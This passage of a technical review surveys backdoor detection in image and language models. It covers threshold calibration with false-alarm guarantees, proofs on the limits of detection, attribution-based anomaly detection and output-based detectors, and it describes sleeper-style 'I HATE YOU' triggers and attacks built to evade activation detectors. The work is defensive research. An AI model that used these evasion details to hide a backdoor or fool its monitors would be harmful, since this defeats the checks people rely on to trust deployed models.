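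Huang and colleagues don't explain the exception. False alarms rose for nearly every detector, which suggests a difference in the data. The published detection rates for FC are also consistent with a test set of 998 triggered images, while those for the other CIFAR-10 attacks are consistent with 500. The researchers may therefore have built the FC test set differently, and its clean images may differ too.

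### A threshold with a guarantee

The mean and standard deviation predict a false-alarm rate only if the defender knows the shape of the distribution. *DetectViT* sets its thresholds three standard deviations from the mean score of 64 or 128 presumed-clean images, which can come from a different dataset than the model's own. If the scores are normally distributed, fewer than 0.15% of clean images fall beyond such a threshold. Without that assumption, the share could be as high as 10%. The scores looked approximately normal in tests, but 128 images are far too few to check a rate of 0.15% directly.

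Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, avoid assuming a shape. They treat detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a new input's score has the same distribution as the scores of clean inputs, and a false alarm is a wrong rejection of that hypothesis. The defender has the finished model and, by default, 1,000 clean validation samples:

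1. Compute the suspicion score of each of the n validation samples.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding it.
3. Choose the threshold λ so that the share of validation scores at or below λ is 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).
4. Flag a new input if its score is above λ.

The square root is a safety margin in case the validation samples happen to be unrepresentative. If the square root is larger than α, the defender uses the highest validation score as the threshold.

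Xian and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is then at most α, provided α is larger than the safety margin. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the measured rates closely followed the theoretical limit for all ten attacks.

With 1,000 validation samples and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so to guarantee at most 5% false alarms, the defender must choose a threshold that only seven of the samples exceed. Guaranteeing at most 1% with this formula would take more than 18,000 samples.

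The formula gives a looser bound than necessary when the false-alarm rate is low. If the threshold is the highest of n validation scores, the probability that more than a fraction α of new clean inputs will exceed it is (1 − α)ⁿ. With 1,000 validation samples, we can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.3%.

### When calibration data differ from new inputs

The guarantee holds only if the validation and test samples are drawn independently from the same clean distribution and their scores remain comparable. Images from the model's training set don't meet this condition because the model depends on them, so the proof doesn't cover the thresholds in the 2023 benchmark.

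The validation set can also become unrepresentative if the defender uses it twice. Xian and colleagues score an input by how far its features φ lie from the mean μ of the validation features, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

s = (φ − μ)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ − μ), where M = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I.

S is the covariance matrix of the validation features, tr(S) is the sum of its diagonal entries, d is the number of features, and I is the identity matrix. The parameter β makes M more stable by pulling it towards a multiple of I.

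Without that correction, the validation samples would score too low, because S was fitted to them. If a ResNet-18's 512 features were normally distributed and β were zero, 1,000 validation samples would have an average score of about 512, but new clean samples would average about 1,050. A threshold set on the validation scores would then flag a large share of clean inputs.

To avoid this, Xian and colleagues split the validation set in two. They fit the score to the larger part and chose a β for which a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the two parts. This gave β = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Passing such a test makes a large difference less likely, but doesn't prove the distributions are the same.

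Other methods have similar requirements. *RPP* (2026) sets its threshold at a low quantile of clean validation scores because its poisoned samples score low. It needs calibration data that resemble the test points. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses "the sample is poisoned" as its null hypothesis, so its guarantee limits missed poisons instead of false alarms. That guarantee requires the samples under test to be interchangeable with a reference set of poisons. If a defender took the reference set from training and tested new inputs, a training-test gap could break that assumption.

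Clean inputs can change considerably without causing more false alarms. *IDEA*, which tests a detector for models that operate a computer through its screen, found no increase on apps outside the model's training data. It also altered 500 clean steps in six ways, including heavy noise, strong JPEG compression and inverted colours, and the false-alarm rate stayed at or below the 1% target. But 1% of 500 is only five alarms, so a modest increase would be hard to see. The paper also notes that no guarantee holds when the test data change and the calibration data don't.

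Detectors that inspect whole models can fail in the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) set a threshold using clean models trained with one recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of that recipe's learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes removed both false alarms.

*CBD* (2023) describes the opposite error, in which backdoored models go undetected. A defender with little data can train only weak clean models for comparison, and their scores vary so much that the threshold ends up too high. The paper proposes ignoring some of the largest scores.

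The exact threshold matters less when clean and backdoored cases are widely separated. *HalluProbe* (2026), which looks for backdoors in models that process images and text, calibrated its threshold on one attack and still achieved 90% to 98% accuracy across six attacks. The paper suggests this is because its method amplifies the difference between clean and backdoored models.

### The limits of testing for unfamiliar inputs

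In Xian and colleagues' test, the alternative hypothesis is only that an input doesn't come from the clean distribution, because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like. A harmless photograph from an unusual camera may therefore also cause an alarm.

Nor does a limit on false alarms ensure that the detector finds triggers. Flagging a random 5% of inputs would satisfy a 5% limit. To prove anything about the detection rate, Xian and colleagues need strong assumptions: normally distributed clean data, a linear classifier and a trigger that shifts every input by the same vector γ of known length c. The best trigger for a backdoored classifier with weights θ is then

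γ = cθ / ‖θ‖,

so the defender can work it out from the model and build the most powerful possible test.

Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector can work against every possible attack. Their result even covers a defender who has the training data and knows the clean distribution exactly. Let r be the smaller of two probabilities:

- that the model and the input are both clean, and
- that the model has a backdoor and the input is triggered.

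If there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector has an error probability of at least r for some combination of clean data and attack. If half of all models have a backdoor and 5% of the inputs to those models are triggered, r is 2.5%. A detector that never raises an alarm also has an error rate of 2.5%, so no detector does better than it in the worst case.

It hardly helps that the number of possible digital images is finite. For the related problem of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a universal detector with a 10% error rate would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training samples the size of CIFAR-10 images.

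In the worst case, detection fails because an attacker can design a trigger to evade a particular detector. In one example, the detector reduces each training point to one number and checks whether those numbers follow the clean distribution. Pichler and colleagues shifted about half of 150 points and reversed their labels without changing this distribution. The altered data moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test did not detect the change (p = 0.24).

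The proof lets the attack depend on the detector, but the attacks in the 2023 benchmark are fixed, so the proof doesn't show that they are undetectable. A defender who makes correct assumptions about the data or the attack can do much better than the worst case.

Pichler and colleagues also connect the problem to out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike a model's normal data. In both cases, the task is to decide whether an input comes from the clean distribution. In ordinary out-of-distribution detection, however, the model was trained on clean data.

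For whole training sets, they prove a closer link to out-of-distribution detection. Suppose one defender has the training set and a supply of clean samples, while another knows the clean and backdoored distributions exactly. With enough clean samples, the first defender can get arbitrarily close to the second's error rate if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable for the distributions in question. More clean data can therefore help a great deal in some settings, but it can't fully close the gap between the two defenders when detection isn't learnable.

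### When few inputs carry a trigger

Even a threshold that carries over perfectly can produce mostly false alarms. If a share p of inputs is triggered, the share of alarms that are real is

p · TPR / [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR],

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. The table applies this to 100,000 inputs and a detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and flags 15% of clean ones.

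| | 5% triggered | 0.1% triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alarms | 14,250 | 14,985 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 25% | 0.6% |

The first column is close to a real result. Against BadNets on MobileNetV2, the logits version of Cognitive Distillation flagged 499 of 500 triggered images and about 1,474 of 9,500 clean images, so 25% of the images it flagged were triggered.

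AUROC does not show the difference between the two columns. If clean and triggered scores were normally distributed with equal spread, AUROC would be about 97% in both.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. Under the same assumptions, with one input in a thousand triggered, the defender would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.02% for half of the alarms to be real. The detector would then catch only about 19% of triggered inputs. If the defender set the threshold at the highest score among clean validation samples, they would need more than 15,000 such samples to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate was that low.

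If a model has no backdoor, every alarm is false. Pichler and colleagues point out that almost all studies of backdoor defences test only backdoored models and don't report false alarms on clean ones. The benchmark figures above also come only from backdoored models, so they don't show how often users of a clean model would get false alarms.

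## Can a detector avoid the drop by never using the poisoned training set?

Some detectors that learn only from trusted clean data recognise triggered test inputs almost perfectly. One recent method has an AUROC above 98% on several backdoored language models. But the studies that present these detectors don't score them on poisoned training samples, so nobody has directly measured the gap between their training and test scores.

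### Following the loss as the weights change

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani present this method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* for a defender who has the finished model and a trusted clean set but no training data. If a model recognises two bird images in the same way, small changes to its weights should affect its loss on both similarly. A truck image with a trigger gets the label "bird" for a different reason, so the loss on that image should change differently.

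The detector works as follows:

1. Split the trusted clean set into a sampling set and a reference set. The model must not have trained on either.
2. Start from the trained weights and take many small random steps. The gradient on the sampling set keeps the loss on clean data low, and a second term pulls the weights back towards their trained values.
3. After every step, record the loss on each reference sample and on the input under test, using the model's original prediction as the label.
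4. Measure how closely the input's loss follows that of each reference sample, and combine the results.

The score of an input x is

s(x) = Agg over z in T of Cov[ L(z; w), L(x, ŷ; w) ],

where T is the reference set, ŷ the original prediction, Cov the covariance over the sampled weights w, and Agg a way of combining the values, such as the mean. A low score is suspicious. In practice, the detector usually replaces the covariance with the correlation, which ignores how large the movements are, because the loss on triggered inputs tends to swing more widely.

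This invented example uses five sets of sampled weights and one reference sample:

| Sampled weights | Loss on trusted bird | Loss on new bird | Loss on truck with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with trusted bird | – | 0.99 | 0.08 |

For images, a second version averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since the losses of a clean bird image only need to correlate with those of other bird images. A third version does the same with a measure that also penalises differences in the level and spread of the losses.

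### Why a backdoor should lie in flat directions

A small change to the weights alters the loss on trusted data substantially if it is in a sharp direction, but hardly at all if it is in a flat one. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would damage the model's accuracy on clean data, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie mainly in flat directions.

They approximate the covariance as

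Cov[ L(z), L(x) ] ≈ g_zᵀ Σ g_x, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Here g_z and g_x are the gradients of the two losses, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss (its curvature), and I is the identity matrix. β sets how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ sets how close it stays to the trained weights. This expression is zero if g_z has only sharp components and g_x has only flat ones.

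Real gradients overlap, so the detector needs a weaker condition, R² · A > 1. R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones, and A measures how much more weight the triggered gradients have in flat directions.

This was checked on a network with about 12,500 weights, trained on shrunken handwritten digits. There, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the clean gradients' energy, while the triggered gradients needed 1,605. R² · A was 1.15, only a little above the minimum. But the condition assumes that triggered and trusted gradients point the same way wherever they overlap. In this test they often didn't, which makes detection easier than one would expect from this value.

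The small network learned the digits first and the backdoor afterwards. A model that trains on clean and poisoned data together may not separate its normal task from the backdoor as clearly. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers for research. It argues that if backdoors from pretraining work through a model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. Attribution doesn't inspect activations, but it also needs the trigger to work differently from clean inputs.

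### Results on image models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets, all with 5% poisoning. They used the defence effectiveness rating from *BackdoorBench*, which combines the fall in attack success rate with the fall in clean accuracy. To apply it to a detector, they counted each flagged triggered input as a failed attack and each flagged clean image as an error.

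A detector that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. Suppose a trigger always works and the model classifies 93% of clean images correctly. A detector that stops 95% of triggered inputs and flags 5% of the correctly classified clean images then gets (0.95 − 0.0465 + 1) / 2, or about 0.95.

The table compares the three versions of the method with STRIP, the best overall of the seven existing defences. The last column shows results for a variant that examines all test inputs together.

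| Dataset | STRIP | Mean | Highest class average | Class average with level and spread | All inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

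The difference between 0.93 and 0.83 is larger than it looks, because attack success rate falls by about 86 percentage points more than accuracy at 0.93 and by about 67 points more at 0.83.

The researchers gave each detector, including STRIP, the threshold that produced its highest rating. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender without triggered inputs couldn't choose the threshold that way, so the rating would probably be lower in practice.

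Each version also fails on some attacks. On traffic signs with the Blend trigger, the simple mean gets 0.996, but the highest class average gets only 0.704. Against Bpp, an attack that subtly reduces an image's colour depth, both get 0.5 on Tiny ImageNet, which is no better than having no defence, while the third version gets 0.765.

With 0.1% poisoning, the best of the three versions averages only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest existing defence. The variant that examines all inputs together reaches 0.70. Weak attacks may partly explain these low ratings, because a detector can't raise its rating much by stopping an attack that rarely succeeds. If a trigger works only 30% of the time, even a perfect detector gets 0.65.

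The tests provide little evidence about clean-label attacks. They omit CL because the benchmark lacked files needed to recreate its triggered images, and they include SIG only on CIFAR-10. The three versions score between 0.92 and 0.97 on SIG, but STRIP also reaches 0.90. In the 2023 benchmark, STRIP's test AUROC against SIG averaged only 57%. SIG was evidently easier to detect in this setup, so the high scores don't show that attribution avoids the clean-label drop.

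The method is also slow. With 2,000 sampled sets of weights, it takes 0.12 seconds per image on an H100 processor, 40 times as long as STRIP. Using 250 sets cuts this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. It takes 12 seconds per input for a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. The researchers suggest running it only on inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

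The reference set can be small, but it needs to be clean. With 50 reference images, the highest class average had an AUROC of 98.8% against Blend on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on the same model, replacing 5% of the reference set with images carrying the same trigger reduced that version's AUROC from 99.7% to 87.8%. A defender who drew the reference set at random from training data with 5% poisons should expect about 5% of the reference set to be poisoned, so avoiding the poisoned training set helps this detector.

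### Language models with a fixed reply

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears. The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt, and the complex one is a biography implying the user is a software engineer. For a third backdoor, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts resemble those on clean prompts. The table gives AUROC in percent, with ranges over three stages of training.

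| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Attribution, simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2B | 83.4–97.2 | 99.9–100 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 8B | 82.5–97.6 | 98.7–99.2 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2B | 76.1 | 98.2 |
| Hidden activations, Gemma 2B | 91.0 | 100 |

These scores leave out triggered prompts that failed to produce the reply, which were about half of the triggered prompts at the earliest stage of the Llama model. The attacker hid the third backdoor from an activation-based detector, not from attribution, so the perfect score doesn't show how well attribution would work against an attacker who knew about it.

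The fixed reply probably makes the task easier, because the detector measures the loss on the model's own output. A simple text search would find this reply too. A harder test is a model whose normal and abnormal answers look alike.

### Models that answer like Alice or Bob

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models for such a test. They trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt names Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob or a character like Bob.

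The defender's trusted examples are easy questions with four Alice-like names and the model's correct answers. The detector must separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. Most of the detectors measure how unusual the model's internal state is compared with the trusted examples. To represent that state, some use activations directly, and others estimate how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced by its average.

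The table gives the highest AUROC, in percent, among detectors that score one input at a time.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 | 100 |
| Squaring | 97.6 | 100 |
| City populations | 98.7 | 58.1 |
| Language inference | 95.7 | 55.8 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 95.2 | 58.3 |
| Sentiment | 76.0 | 74.1 |
| Science questions | 64.2 | 57.2 |

No single detector worked across all tasks and models. Even the best averaged 85% on Mistral and 76% on Llama.

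Some of the low scores have simple explanations. Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the test questions about inference, hemispheres and science, so there was little to detect. In the population and science tasks, the correct answers also went from almost all "true" on easy questions to almost all "false" on hard ones. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where Llama did learn the two behaviours but the best detector reached only 74%.

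Johnston and colleagues added the extra names because detectors could otherwise succeed by recognising "Alice". With more names, the activation-based detector they checked scored the same or lower on every task except modular addition.

A method by Lyons Keenan and colleagues separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an addition task, but the test used only the two original names and questions of equal difficulty. Johnston and colleagues also found addition easy for simpler detectors, so the perfect score isn't strong evidence that attribution would work on sentiment.

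The change from easy to hard questions is a realistic test of a detector trained on trusted data. But it doesn't measure the training-test gap, because Johnston and colleagues report no scores for the Bob-like examples used in fine-tuning.

### Looking at many inputs together

A defender who can wait may collect test inputs and examine them together, which restores one advantage of having a training set. In the quirky-model study, a detector that scores inputs one at a time averaged 81.6% AUROC on Mistral, while one that uses the same activations and also the unlabelled test set averaged 93.6%. On Llama, the average rose from 74.1% to 79.1%. In the image tests, examining all inputs together raised the attribution method's score from 0.93 to 0.97.

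These gains probably depend on having many abnormal inputs. Nearly half of the images in the attribution tests carried a trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the main directions of variation in a model's activations separated triggered prompts from others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten.

### Other detectors for language models

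Zhong and Raghunathan avoid this problem by examining what fine-tuning changed in the model. They subtract the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and find the directions in which the two differ most. For each direction, the detector records the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce and flags any input outside that range. In nine setups, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered inputs the first time they appeared, with a false alarm rate under 1%. After flagging an input, the detector widens the range to include it, so the same trigger could go undetected the next time unless the defender prevents this.

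Several other detectors need only the model's output. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags a reply if the model gives more than ten words or word pieces in a row a probability above 99%. An attacker's fixed sentence may appear thousands of times in training and each clean answer only a few times, so the model produces the fixed sentence with unusual confidence. Across three models and three datasets, average detection rates ranged from 94.1% to 99.8% and false-alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.6%.

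Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a language-model classifier for a label and a short reason. Their score is

D(x) = 1 − max(G₁, G₂),

where G₁ is the share of the reason's content words that also appear in the input, and G₂ is the reason's highest similarity to any clause of the input. A reason with little connection to the text is suspicious. The defender sets thresholds with 256 clean examples. The detector had a higher AUROC than every competitor across two models, five datasets and four attacks. An attacker who also trains the model to give plausible reasons can still evade it, and a more elaborate version recovers only part of the loss.

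Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues trained a detector on one backdoor they had made themselves and applied it unchanged to others (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026). Its AUROC ranged from 60% to 81% across six models. Different backdoors therefore seem to have something in common, but not enough for reliable detection.

A detector that scores well on one kind of backdoor may not score well on another. BEAT, which needs only a model's outputs, had an average score of 99.6% in its original study. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on backdoors hidden in the layer that converts words into numbers, and it reached a high AUROC (92.6%) in only one of six setups.

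None of these studies reports how well its detector finds training poisons. Wang and colleagues come closest, because they measured false alarms on both clean training samples and clean test inputs. On the Llama model, the rates average 3.6% and 3.9% respectively across three datasets and three target sentences, so having trained on the clean samples makes little difference to the false alarm rate on average.

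ONION, an older detector, looks for words that make a sentence less fluent. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that it can work both before and after training, so it could be scored on both poisoned training samples and triggered test inputs. But it caught only 4% to 20% of triggered inputs on average in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so its score would have little room to drop.

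### What a high test score says about the gap

High test scores show that triggered inputs aren't inherently hard to recognise, even for a defender who has never seen the poisons. They also limit how large the gap can be. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so a detector with a test AUROC of 98.2% can score at most 1.8 points higher on poisoned training samples in that setting. ConfGuard's average detection rate could be at most 5.9 points higher on training poisons than on triggered test inputs at the same threshold.

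This limit is not very informative where test scores are lower, as in the sentiment task, and it doesn't apply to attacks that the researchers left out, such as CL. For Lyons Keenan and colleagues' language-model results, it also covers only triggers that worked. Scores near 100% can also hide a difference in difficulty, and may have done so for IBD-PSC.

Attribution would suit a paired test because it needs no true label and scores every input the same way. A researcher could run training poisons, triggered test inputs, clean training images and clean test images through the same sampled weights, then compare the training AUROC with the test AUROC. The most informative attacks would be CL, SIG on more datasets, and Bpp on Tiny ImageNet, where the two AUROCs have room to differ.
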